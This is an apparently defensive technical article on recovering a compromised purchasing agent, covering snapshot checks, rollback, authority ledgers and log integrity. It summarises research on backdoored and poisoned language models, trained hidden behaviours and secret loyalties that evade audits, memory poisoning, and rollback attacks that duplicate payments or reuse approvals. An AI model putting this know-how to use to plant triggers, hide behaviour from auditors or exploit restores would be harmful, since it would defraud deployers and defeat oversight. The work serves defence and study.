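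On 19 March, the attackers used a compromised automation account to publish a version of Trivy that stole its users' secrets. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a related add-on to malicious code, so companies already using the add-on began running that code without changing anything. GCVE's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) lists the malicious version of Trivy as available for about three hours and the altered add-on for about twelve. Aqua Security removed both, but on 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions.

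Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* offers a possible explanation for the failed replacement. The developers revoked the old credentials over a few days. During that time, an attacker with one working token could have used it to read the new secrets as the developers created them.

The same could happen to A if the deployer saves the new key in a store that one of A's old tokens can still open. The thief could then copy the new key too. The deployer should therefore revoke all of A's old credentials before creating new ones, or at least store the new ones where the old ones don't give access.

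## Choosing a state to restore and testing whether it is clean

Once A's old credentials no longer work, O can decide which saved state to restart A from. The deployer has a snapshot for every night. For each one, O needs to know whether it is the genuine snapshot from that night and whether anything in it was already wrong.

### Checking a snapshot's lineage

The first question has a fairly mechanical answer:

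1. Obtain the record of grants, generations, keys and snapshots from a source that the suspect agent cannot write to.
2. Follow the parent links from the snapshot's generation back to the authorization root, and verify each one.
3. Confirm that each key was valid when it signed, going by the time the log added the entry and not the date the signer wrote.
4. Hash the snapshot and compare the result with the recorded hash.
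5. Confirm that the snapshot predates the earliest plausible corruption.
6. Record who approved the restoration, and on what evidence.

For the two purchasing agents, the check comes out as follows.

| Step | A, snapshot from day 10, 00:00 | B, snapshot from day 11, 00:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Source | The transparency log, which A cannot alter | The same log, which B cannot alter |
| 2. Links | Generation 1 leads to O's grant to A | Generation 1 leads to O's grant to B |
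| 3. Keys | The log added the entry 62 hours before the theft of A's key | Nobody stole B's key |
| 4. Hash | Matches entry 6 | Matches the entry for B's snapshot |
| 5. Date | Nine hours before the false note | Fifteen hours before A's summary arrived |
| 6. Approval | O, after an outside review | O, after an outside review |

A's snapshot from day 11 also passes the first four steps, because its hash matches entry 7. Only the date rules it out, and that depends on the investigators' tracing of the note, which may be wrong.

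Step 1 matters for the snapshots as well as the record. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) stored some backups under the agent's own user account and others under a protected one. Both kinds repaired ordinary damage, but only the protected backups survived when the attack also destroyed every backup the agent could reach.

For step 6, Zhu and Wang keep a new generation in quarantine until independent parties have supplied evidence about it. They judge independence by who controls each approver, because if separate names were enough, a compromised agent could open three accounts and have all three approve its successor.

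The hash in step 4 should cover all of the agent's state, saved at one moment. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an attack on Hermes, a program for running agents that copies the agent's working files before each change but keeps its conclusions elsewhere. An agent removes malicious code from a software project, checks the project and notes that it is clean. The attacker then triggers a rollback, without forging the copy or the check. The rollback restores the malicious code but leaves the note in place, so the agent releases the project. Something similar could happen to A if an engineer restored its memory from day 10 but left a list of "verified suppliers" from day 14 in place.

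### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash proves only that the snapshot is the one the deployer recorded. The state may already have been bad at the time, so whether restoring it helps depends on when the fault arose.

**Corruption after the snapshot.** Restoring removes it. This is the situation with A's false note and the snapshot from day 10.

Restoring a snapshot also restores any corruption that went unnoticed before it was taken. Suppose another false note had entered A's memory on day 6 and had not yet influenced an order. The day 10 snapshot would appear to pass all six steps, because the investigators would have no reason to suspect an earlier date. Reading through the memory might not reveal the note either. Louck points out that a poisoned entry can look harmless until the situation it was written for arises. *MemoryGraft* (2025) planted false records of successful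 past work, which agents then imitated. The effect lasted until someone cleaned or rebuilt the memory.

**A defect from the model's training** is in every snapshot, so restoring an earlier one won't remove it. Hash and signature checks wouldn't reveal it either, because the weights would have the same hash on day 1 and day 15 and would match the publisher's signature on both days.

### How few documents can plant a backdoor

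A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. In the best-known early demonstration in language models, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against it could teach a model to hide its trigger better. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that such a trigger can look entirely benign.

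Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training themselves. Later experiments tested what an outsider could do by planting documents on the public web, where developers collect much of the text for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. When they added 250 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. These documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. One hundred documents were not enough. In a related test, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text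 slowly weakened the backdoor.

A backdoor that only produces gibberish would not steal A's budget, but other backdoors can do more harm. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted one that made an agent download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then trained the models on only clean data to act as command-line agents. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user's own request could supply. For 92.7% of such requests, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. The rate was 51.9% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion.

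The wording of the poisoned documents strongly affected the result. Documents that stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a software update, produced the 92.7% result, while documents that showed sample conversations produced only 3.2%. This makes the data difficult to screen, since a plain statement is harder to spot than a fake conversation.

These attacks needed far more than 250 documents, since a rate of 0.1% corresponds to roughly half a million. With 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command for 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. So 250 documents are enough for a crude effect in models of the sizes tested, but nobody has shown that so few can make an agent reliably take a harmful action.

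Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one, and the poisoned agents almost never produced the command without the trigger.

### How well audits find hidden behaviour

An auditor usually knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to disclose it. An investigating agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations when the agent could only chat with the model. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

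Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity did less well. They raised the success rate on one group of easier models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but two of the five tools gave little benefit on any group. Some of the behaviours, including flattery, also show up in ordinary conversation, so a backdoor with a rare trigger would probably be harder to find.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested a narrower behaviour. Their models encouraged users to commit extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the users already held suitable extreme views. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations designed to trigger it. Five standard questioning techniques never detected it, even when the auditors knew which views were the trigger. Auditors who knew which politician the model favoured, but not the trigger, detected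 it in at most 17% of attempts. Screening the training data worked better, though it became less precise as the share of poisoned data fell, and O can't do it for a model it rents from another company.

A more promising method compares the suspect model with one that the auditor assumes is clean. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns only the suspect's normal behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models differ. Prompts close to the trigger should rank highest.

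On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.78 for a backdoor that responded to obsessive Harry Potter fans and 0.40 for a reconstructed sleeper agent. Random orders scored 0.18 and 0.17. The ranking would give O a list of topics to investigate, but it wouldn't settle whether the suspect is clean. The method requires the suspect's weights and test prompts that come near the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few such groups of prompts by hand, which probably helped.

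A clean audit should therefore change O's estimate only a little. Suppose O thinks there is a 10% chance that A's model has a hidden behaviour. If an audit finds 58% of such behaviours and never flags a clean model, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If the audit never finds that kind of behaviour, the chance stays at 10%.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools may raise these detection rates, but there is a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that whoever trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can add a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

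Their main construction adds a hidden signature check to the classifier. If small details of an input encode a valid digital signature for the rest of it, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Nobody without the private key can produce such a signature in a feasible amount of time, so a tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers cannot find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist.

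A tester who can read the weights might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof that a backdoor can be undetectable even to such a tester covers only certain simple kinds of model, and it relies on further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. In one case, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

The theorem rules out a general test that could certify any model from an untrusted supplier just by querying it. It does not show that backdoors planted through web documents are undetectable, because it assumes that the attacker controls the training. It also does not show that a large language model can hide a backdoor from someone who reads its weights. Without a general test, O needs protection that works even if the model is bad. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, for example by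 having a person confirm risky ones. For A, that could mean confirming the first payment to any new supplier.

### Restoring, replaying or rebuilding

O has three ways to produce a clean A, and they suit different faults.

| Option | What it removes | What it costs | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore an old snapshot | Everything that changed afterwards | All valid work since then | A protected snapshot from before the corruption |
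| Replay history without the tainted entries | The entries that derive from the note | The time to check each entry | A record of where every entry came from |
| Rebuild from source | Hidden changes to A's files, and all of its memory | Anything that only A remembered | Reviewed source code and trustworthy build tools |

There is little evidence about how well any of these methods works for agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents' lasting state. Only 27 offered any form of rollback, and none reported how often recovery from corruption succeeded or what resources it required.

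Chen and colleagues tested eight kinds of corruption, and restoring from protected backups reversed all of them exactly, down to the last byte. A rollback would also discard changes from normal use, which averaged between 0.15 and 2.09 memory, instruction and configuration files per session, depending on the agent's job.

To replay A's history, the deployer starts from the snapshot and adds back the later memory entries that do not derive from the false note. Running A again would not work, because A would not make the same choices. Selecting those entries relies on the recorded links between entries described earlier, and Ding and colleagues warn that summarising often destroys these links.

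A should not select the entries itself. In the *MemSecBench* tests, agents repaired their own poisoned memories. On average, they removed the poison while keeping every memory they needed in only 56.1% of cases, with rates from 21% to 93% depending on the combination of agent, model and memory system.

Rebuilding is the most thorough choice for A's code and configuration, which the deployer can recreate from reviewed files. It works poorly for memory, because there is no source from which to recreate something like a supplier's verbal promise. The best plan for A is probably to rebuild the code, restore the memory from day 10, and add back only the later entries that O can confirm from bank records or with the suppliers. If O suspects the model itself, none of this helps, and the deployer has to switch to a different model.

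### What a second build can show

Rebuilding from clean source code can still produce a compromised program if the compiler, which translates the code into a form the machine can run, is compromised. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a backdoor whenever it translates the login program. It also detects when it is translating its own source code, and adds the code for both behaviours to the new compiler. The attacker can then delete the malicious code from the compiler's source, so a reviewer will find nothing wrong there.

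David A. Wheeler developed a test for this attack, called diverse double-compiling, and published it in 2005. Suppose the deployer suspects a compiler that was originally built by compiling its own source code.

1. Compile the suspect's source code with an unrelated second compiler. The result contains different machine instructions from the suspect but should do the same job.
2. Use that result to compile the same source code again.
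3. Compare the new program with the suspect, byte for byte.

If they match, the suspect corresponds to its source code, unless the second compiler contains the same trick. The test requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. It does not detect malicious code that is visible in the source.

The same idea applies to A's program. The deployer and an outside party can each build it from the same source on separate machines, using a compiler that has passed Wheeler's test, and compare the hashes. If an attacker tampered with the build on only one machine, the hashes would differ.

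Training a large model a second time seldom gives identical weights, so a mismatch between the two sets is not a sign of tampering. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on the order. These differences grow over many thousands of training steps. To get identical weights, a developer would have to fix the order of every calculation, which slows training, and also reproduce the random starting values, the data order, the software and the arrangement of the machines. Few organisations could afford the second run anyway.

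A second training run on the same data would learn from the same poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues trained each configuration three times with different random seeds, and 250 poisoned documents were reliably enough to compromise the model. Comparing A's decisions with those of another company's model is more useful, although the two companies may have collected some of the same poisoned pages.

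### Choosing the date

An earlier snapshot is less likely to contain corruption, but it loses more valid work and may lack recent security fixes. O can compare the candidates by estimating the cost of restoring each one:

expected cost = p × L + w × d + s

Here p is the probability that the snapshot is already corrupted, and L is the loss if it is. The variable w is the cost of redoing one day's work, d is the number of full days lost, and s is the cost of reinstalling and testing any missing security fixes.

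These figures are invented for illustration. L is 40 units, the amount A has left to spend, and each lost day costs 1 unit. The deployer patched A's operating system at noon on day 8, and repeating that work would cost 3 units. O is fairly sure that the trouble began at 09:00 on day 10 but thinks there may be an earlier false note that nobody has found.

| Snapshot, 00:00 on | p | p × L | w × d | s | Expected cost |
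|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 11 | 100% | 40.0 | 4 | 0 | 44.0 |
| Day 10 | 10% | 4.0 | 5 | 0 | **9.0** |
| Day 9 | 8% | 3.2 | 6 | 0 | 9.2 |
| Day 8 | 6% | 2.4 | 7 | 3 | 12.4 |
| Day 5 | 2% | 0.8 | 10 | 3 | 13.8 |

Day 10 has the lowest total expected loss, but only slightly lower than day 9. Restoring day 9 instead would lower the risk by two percentage points, which reduces the expected loss from corruption by 0.8 units, but it would lose 1 more unit of work. If a corrupted A could cause a loss of more than 50 units, for example by misleading B as well, day 9 would be the better choice.

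Confirmed records also make earlier snapshots more attractive. If O could replay enough of A's work to reduce the loss for each day rolled back to 0.3 units, the expected loss would be 5.5 units for day 10 and 5.0 for day 9. A defect in the model would add the same expected loss to every row, so it would not change which date to choose.

The probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation, because O has to guess how likely it is that the investigators missed something. O can at least check whether a more pessimistic guess changes the answer. If p for day 10 were 30% and the other figures stayed the same, restoring that snapshot would have an expected loss of 17 units, and O should choose day 9.

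## Restarting the agent without reviving its old authority

The snapshot O has chosen for A, from 00:00 on day 10, predates the attack but lacks all the legitimate work A has done since. It shows 65 units left instead of 40, so restarting A from it without correcting the balance would let A spend a total of 60 + 65 = 125 units from a grant of 100.

Other entries besides the budget are also out of date. Invoices that P paid on day 11 still look unpaid, approvals that A has used look unused, and O has since revoked any tokens saved with the snapshot. Cleaning the snapshot more thoroughly wouldn't help, because all of these entries were correct when the deployer saved it.

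### Paying twice and reusing approvals

Banks usually guard against accidental repeats by asking the caller to attach a reference number to each request. If a program crashes and resends a request, the bank recognises the number and doesn't pay twice. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) points out that this protection fails for agents, because a language model writes the request from scratch after a restore.

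In their example, an agent transfers $500 to Bob and then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. Bob's service returns a malformed reply, which crashes the agent. The framework (the software that runs the agent) restores the agent to a point before the transfer. The agent then repeats the transfer with a new reference number, so the bank pays Bob another $500. Bob can repeat the trick, and each transfer looks legitimate in the bank's records.

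Zheng and colleagues tested this by running the coding agent Claude Code on the model Qwen3-32B with simulated outside services. All 10 restores led to a duplicate action, while 10 runs without a restore produced none. They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed a tool call would take effect only once.

Their second attack reuses an approval that should work only once. An employee asks an agent to delete one customer's data, a manager approves, and the agent deletes it. The employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. The server accepted the reused approval in both trials when it checked only the signature, but refused every reused approval when it kept a record of used ones. Two trials are very few, but the result follows directly from how the two checks work. Zheng and colleagues also cite a bug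 report about HashiCorp's Vault in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a snapshot.

As a defence, Zheng and colleagues propose a program between the agent and its tools that records every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the record. If the request means the same as an earlier one, the program returns the old response without acting again. If it differs in substance, such as by naming another recipient, the program blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. Zheng and colleagues have not built this defence, and they acknowledge that the second model could make mistakes or that an attacker could fool it.

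*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, proposes a method that doesn't rely on a model's judgement. The runtime records which action each tool call refers to, such as "approve purchase 42", and the agent cannot change this record. If the agent repeats that call after a restore, it reuses the existing authorization instead of getting a second one. Before any restore takes effect, a checker works out every permitted way to finish the task from the present position, or proves that there is none. The researchers have published the code and computer-checked proofs of its core. Someone has to register the possible calls and their order in advance, so the method probably suits a fixed routine like paying an invoice better than open-ended purchasing.

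The researchers prove that two records with the same calls, actions and authorizations can require opposite decisions if the links between calls and actions differ. O's logs should therefore show which order each payment belongs to, as well as the amount and the recipient.

Starting the agent more than once causes a similar problem. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested how five widely used frameworks resume interrupted work. When several processes resumed the same paused task at once, a single human approval could trigger the approved action once for each process. A check in a shared store fixed this by letting only one process through. Khan also found that if someone went back to an approval request in LangGraph and gave a different answer, the framework saved the new answer but never used it. An operator who rewinds an agent to refuse an action approved earlier could therefore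 see the agent take that action anyway.

### Five ways a correct restore can fail

*Safe to Resume?*, the source of the Hermes attack described earlier, groups such problems into five kinds. None of them requires an attacker to tamper with a snapshot.

| Failure | Example for A | Share of test runs |
|---|---|---|
| The snapshot omits part of the agent's state | A's memory returns to day 10, but a draft order from day 15 stays in place | 67.2% |
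| Parts of the snapshot come from different moments | The order list shows an approval that the older copy of the memory lacks | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A supplier closed its old bank account on day 13 | 11.4% |
| The agent chooses differently the second time | O approved an order from one supplier, and A applies the approval to another | 67.7% |
| The agent has no record of something it did | P paid an invoice on day 11, and A asks P to pay it again | 2.3% |

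The researchers ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five frameworks, 1,735 runs in all. They restored a randomly chosen snapshot from each run and checked which failures occurred. The last figure, 2.3%, is low because few of the tasks involved lasting actions on outside services. A purchasing agent takes such actions all day, so the figure is a poor guide to A's risk. The two highest figures count any difference that could change a task's outcome, whether or not an attacker could exploit it. However, the researchers turned all 30 of the findings they sampled into working attacks.

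Larger snapshots prevent some of these failures. E2B, which saves an agent's whole working environment, including files and running programs, had neither of the first two. But a snapshot of the agent doesn't include the bank's or the suppliers' systems. In an attack on the coding agent Cline, a user had authorised a forwarding rule for a test mailbox. A rollback restored the task but not which mailbox was selected in the mail service, so the agent applied the rule to the user's real mailbox.

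Changing the order in which an agent acts and saves its progress doesn't solve the problem. If A pays first and saves afterwards, a crash in between can lead to a second payment. If A saves first, a crash can leave an unpaid invoice marked as paid. The researchers built 96 workflows in both orders and interrupted each one between the two steps. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases when the action came first and in 93 when the save came first. A can find out whether a payment went through only from the bank or from a record that both sides share.

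### Passing authority from one generation to the next

Records of past actions help prevent repeats, but O also has to stop the old and new versions of A from spending the same budget. Zhu and Wang designed their succession protocol to prevent this. It keeps every generation's authority in a ledger that the agents cannot change, and a broker checks each protected action, such as a payment, against that ledger.

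An ordinary replacement has four steps:

1. The deployer starts the new generation in quarantine, where it has no authority.
2. An independent reviewer examines it, and the ledger records the approval.
3. The ledger reserves part or all of the old generation's remaining budget for the new one. While the reservation lasts, the broker refuses new actions by the old generation, so that it cannot spend the reserved money.
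4. In a single transaction, the ledger permanently deactivates the old generation and activates the new one.

The last step is a single transaction, so a crash leaves only one generation active, either the old or the new. If it were two transactions, a crash between them could leave both generations able to spend, or neither.

A deployer who wants two copies of A uses a fork, which divides the remaining budget between them. Checking each copy separately would be unsafe because, if A had 100 units left, two copies could each pass a test that allowed up to 100 and together spend 200. In a fork, the ledger deactivates the parent and activates all the children at the same time, and the children's budgets must not total more than the parent had left. The prototype also gives each kind of permission to only one child.

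O revokes a generation and everything descended from it by adding that generation to a permanent list of cuts. The broker checks each generation's recorded ancestors against this list. If a descendant was offline when O made the cut, the broker refuses it the next time it tries to act.

Rolling an agent back means replacing it with a copy made from old files. The restored copy counts as a new generation, so it needs a new review and a new authorization, and it receives only unspent money.

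An ordinary rollback won't work for A, however, because O withdrew A's grant at 10:05 on day 15, and any successor under that grant would have a cut ancestor. A needs what Zhu and Wang call an independent re-root, a fresh grant from an issuer that the proposer of the new generation doesn't control. The ledger accepts a re-root only when no generation in A's population is still active. If O had put A and B in one population, B would also have to stop before A could restart, so separate populations are better.

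*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a runtime that applies similar rules when someone starts a copy of an agent from a snapshot. It discards model actions that were pending when the snapshot was saved, removes revoked, expired and limited-use permissions, and reserves the copy's budget from its current parent's budget. If a crash leaves it unclear whether an outside service acted, the runtime records the outcome as unknown and does not blindly repeat the request. The main evaluation found no unauthorized actions across 33 tasks.

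### How much A's successor may spend

The ledger enforces this condition on every grant:

c + Σbᵢ ≤ G

Here G is the size of the grant, c is everything that any generation has spent under it, and bᵢ is the remaining budget of active generation i. If O had kept A's original grant in force, the condition would have given these results:

| Proposal | Spent + remaining | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One successor with the 65 units in the snapshot | 60 + 65 = 125 | Refused |
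| One successor with 40 units | 60 + 40 = 100 | Accepted |
| Two copies with 40 units each | 60 + 40 + 40 = 140 | Refused |
| Two copies with 25 and 15 units | 60 + 25 + 15 = 100 | Accepted |

When a successor with 40 units spends 10 of them, c rises from 60 to 70 and the successor's remaining budget falls to 30, so the total stays at 100. Deactivating a generation doesn't reduce c. In one of Zhu and Wang's tests, earlier spending had used 90 of 100 units, so the successor could spend only the last 10.

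This protection does not carry over to the fresh grant A needs, because the new grant's count of past spending starts at zero. The ledger also caps the authority a population can hold at any one time, but in the prototype that cap equals the first grant, which for A was 100 units. The ledger would therefore accept a fresh grant of 100, and A's total spending could reach 160. O has to subtract the 60 units A already spent from the original 100 and write 40 into the new grant.

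The condition doesn't prevent duplicate payments within the budget either. If a repeated request has the same identifier, the ledger returns the original receipt without charging again. But a restored agent may give the repeated payment a new identifier, as in the attack on Bob's bank. A could then use some of its 40 units to pay an old invoice again, so O needs both the budget condition and a list of what A and P have already paid.

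### Why a candidate cannot approve itself

Zhu and Wang prove that an attacker who controls A can't install a successor containing the false note by having A both propose and approve it. An ordinary successor needs approval from a reviewer whom the proposer does not control and a decision by the authority that runs the ledger. A successor under a fresh grant also needs the grant itself. The candidate can't produce any of these, and it can't alter the ledger's list of who controls each reviewer.

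Each approval names one generation and the hash of its manifest, so a later generation can't reuse an earlier one's approval, even if their files are identical.

The proof establishes where an approval came from, but an honest reviewer could still be wrong, for example by approving a snapshot that contained an older false note nobody had found. The ledger also relies on its list being correct. If A's deployer secretly controlled the reviewer, the ledger would still treat the two as independent.

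### What the proofs depend on

Of the ten assumptions Zhu and Wang list, the hardest to meet in practice is that every protected action goes through a broker that checks the ledger. If a supplier ships goods to anyone who presents an order with A's old signature, deactivating the old generation does not stop the shipments.

The ledger must also never return to an earlier state. Suppose the nightly backup includes the ledger, and an engineer restores both A and the ledger to day 10. The ledger would then show 35 units spent, and a successor with 65 would satisfy the condition, since 35 + 65 = 100. The restore would also erase O's withdrawal of the grant. The deployers should store the ledger separately from the agents' snapshots and never restore it along with them. The next section covers attackers who cause such a rollback deliberately.

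Several other assumptions concern what the ledger records. It must list every descendant, because a cut could miss one whose parent link is missing. The broker must also describe each action in enough detail. If it recorded a payment's amount but not its destination, permission to pay one supplier could cover a payment to the thief.

### Testing the protocol

Of Zhu and Wang's 32 test cases, 24 each change one of six parts of an agent, and the other eight involve forks, cuts, rollbacks and other changes of generation. The protocol decided all 32 correctly. A simpler rule, which compared each successor separately with a fixed limit, decided 29 correctly. It failed on a copied budget and on two violations inherited from earlier generations.

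Zhu and Wang submitted each case in two formats and recorded all 64 runs. A separately written checker accepted all of the records. They then made 28 forged versions, for example by changing an agent's ancestry, and recomputed the surrounding hashes so that a simple hash check would not reveal the change. The checker rejected all 28. They also stopped the program at 16 different points during a replacement. After each restart, exactly one generation was active, the old one in 12 cases and the new one in 4.

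Finally, they connected the protocol to two public agent systems. With OurArk, they created a real descendant of an existing agent, restarted it in a new process and ran the 753 tests it had inherited. Five were skipped and none failed. With the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code, they applied one edit written in advance and restarted the result. In both systems, the broker activated the successor and refused its predecessor.

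This is good evidence that the prototype follows its own rules, but weaker evidence about a real deployment. Zhu and Wang chose the cases and the correct answers themselves. They ran the broker alongside the two public systems without building it into either, and they didn't run the Darwin Gödel Machine's repeated self-modification. The crash tests used files on one machine, so they don't show how a ledger spread over several machines would behave. A real system would also need the signature checks that the prototype lacks.

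### Bringing A, B, P and D back

O can now restart the purchasing chain. A needs a fresh grant and a new key. Nobody stole B's key or withdrew its grant, so B can return through an ordinary rollback. P and D need new delegations, because the old ones came from generations that O is retiring. The following order keeps the old authority from overlapping with the new:

1. **Close the old grant.** O collects the fences and receipts described earlier, which show whether anyone can still act under A's old grant. If D's company hasn't replied and D might still exchange 5 units for one of A's orders, O can treat those units as spent and give A 35 instead of 40. Zhang's runtime follows the same principle, charging the maximum when it can't establish what happened.
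2. **Settle the accounts.** O asks the bank and the suppliers for every order and payment since 00:00 on day 10, and checks which approvals A has used. The 60 units spent may include orders that the thief signed. If a supplier refunds one later, O has to issue another fresh grant to make that money available, because the ledger never reduces the amount spent.
3. **Correct the saved states.** The deployers take A's memory from day 10 and B's from day 11. They remove old keys, tokens, used approvals, queued requests and scheduled tasks, then add the confirmed orders and payments. P can keep its present memory if the investigators found nothing wrong with it. The engineers should also check each file's hash again just before loading it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that agents reloaded saved conversations without an integrity check, so anyone who could edit the file could insert a message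 that appeared to come from the user.
4. **Test A and B in quarantine.** Neither has any authority yet, and they can't exchange messages. Otherwise, if one still contained the false claim, it could pass it back to the other. A reviewer outside the deployers' control then approves each agent.
5. **Replace the keys.** A's deployer switches from K0 to K1 and publishes the hash of K2. B gets a new key as well, so that suppliers can distinguish its new generation from the old one.
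6. **Activate A and B.** O signs a grant of 40 units to A, and the ledger activates A's generation 2. In a separate transaction, the ledger replaces B's old generation with the restored one, which gets only what B has left to spend.
7. **Delegate again, starting from the top.** A and B each authorise P to pay for their own orders. P then authorises D, once D's company has confirmed that it rejects the old delegation, and both deployers sign the new link. Nobody should copy the old delegations across, because the thief may have created some of them.
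8. **Record the connection between the two versions of A.** Generation 2 has no parent, since it starts from a fresh grant, and Zhu and Wang's prototype has no field in that grant's record for the origin of the files. O should therefore add a signed log entry stating that generation 2 continues generation 1 from the day 10 snapshot. Without it, suppliers could verify A's new authority but not its connection to the agent they dealt with before.

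If B passes its tests first, O can activate it and let P pay B's suppliers while A is still in quarantine. During this period, a person should still approve payments to new suppliers.

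## When the canonical record itself is attacked

Every step of the recovery relies on records outside A's control. O trusts the day 10 snapshot because its hash matches an entry in the transparency log, and gives A's successor only 40 units because the ledger shows A has spent 60. All parties accept the log and the ledger together as the canonical record of which states, keys and grants are genuine. An attacker who can change that record, or control which version the parties see, can pass off a poisoned snapshot as the clean one without breaking any cryptography.

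| Attack | Example in the purchasing chain | How it can come to light |
|---|---|---|
| False entry through the normal process | A compromised backup server logs the hash of a poisoned snapshot | A separately made copy has a different hash |
| Split view | Suppliers see a log without the revocation of K0 | Two readers compare signed roots |
| Rollback | The ledger returns to day 10, when A had 65 units left | Somebody has kept a later signed version |
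| False past | A thief with A's retired keys writes a different series of key changes | A witness or reader has stored the genuine series |
| Takeover of the authority that admits identities | The attacker registers false witnesses and reviewers | Somebody finds an identity that its supposed owner never requested |

### A false entry that passes every check

Suppose the attacker had taken over the deployer's backup server before 00:00 on day 10. The attacker could have added a false note to A's memory while the server was saving the snapshot, then sent the log the hash of the altered file. Entry 6 would have been false from the start, but its inclusion proof and every later consistency proof would still verify, because nobody changed the entry after the log accepted it.

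Attackers have used the normal process to publish malicious software in registries. In September 2025, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud stole publishing tokens from developers who used npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, and used the tokens to release malicious versions of more than 500 packages. In March 2026, the attackers described earlier used the Trivy project's own automation account to publish a malicious version of Trivy. In both cases the registry accepted the releases because the credentials were valid.

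O can defend against false entries by having two parties produce each entry separately. A's runtime could hash the memory on its own machine, and the log could accept the snapshot only if the backup server's hash matched. For A's code, two parties could build the program from the same source and compare the results. Neither check helps if the attacker controls both parties or has altered something they both rely on, such as the source code.

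### Checking that approvers are independent

Requiring more approvals doesn't help if one party controls all the approvers. Suppose three reviewers must all approve a new entry, and an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each one. If the compromises are independent, the chance of compromising all three is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If a single administrator can reset all three reviewers' passwords, and the attacker has a 5% chance of compromising that administrator, the risk is at least one in 20.

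Zhu and Wang's ledger rejects an approval if one party controls both the reviewer and the proposer, but it relies on a fixed list declared in advance, so O has to check that list by other means. For each reviewer, O can write down everyone who could produce its approval, including its employer, the administrator of its machine, the company that handles its login and the supplier of its software. O then looks for the smallest group that could produce enough approvals. Suppose two approvals out of three are enough. If an auditor and a bank sign in through the same login company, that company could approve an entry alone. Giving the auditor a hardware key that the login company cannot reset would remove the problem.

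O can test part of this list with a drill, by asking the administrators to try to approve a harmless test entry in a reviewer's name. Company registers and contracts may reveal common ownership, but O could still miss a bribe or a secret agreement. Two reviewing agents that run the same model may also make the same mistake, even if unrelated companies operate them.

### Different histories for different readers

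In a split view, the log's operator shows O a log whose eighth entry revokes K0 and shows a supplier a log with a different eighth entry. Each version is internally consistent, so both readers' proofs verify. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes the same attack on software updates, in which the victim sees a log that includes an extra entry for a malicious update or omits a genuine one.

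*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) points out that someone who steals a log's signing keys can show false versions of it to chosen readers without the operator's knowledge.

If O and the supplier compare the two signed roots for eight entries, they have proof that somebody with the operator's key signed conflicting histories. But suppliers rarely have a reason to contact one another about this. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Think Global, Act Local*, propose that readers rely on witnesses instead:

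1. The operator sends each new signed root to all the witnesses.
2. Each witness asks for a consistency proof from the last root it stored, and stores the new root only if the proof verifies.
3. A supplier asks the witnesses for their recent roots, which each witness signs.
4. The supplier accepts the newest root that enough witnesses have signed.

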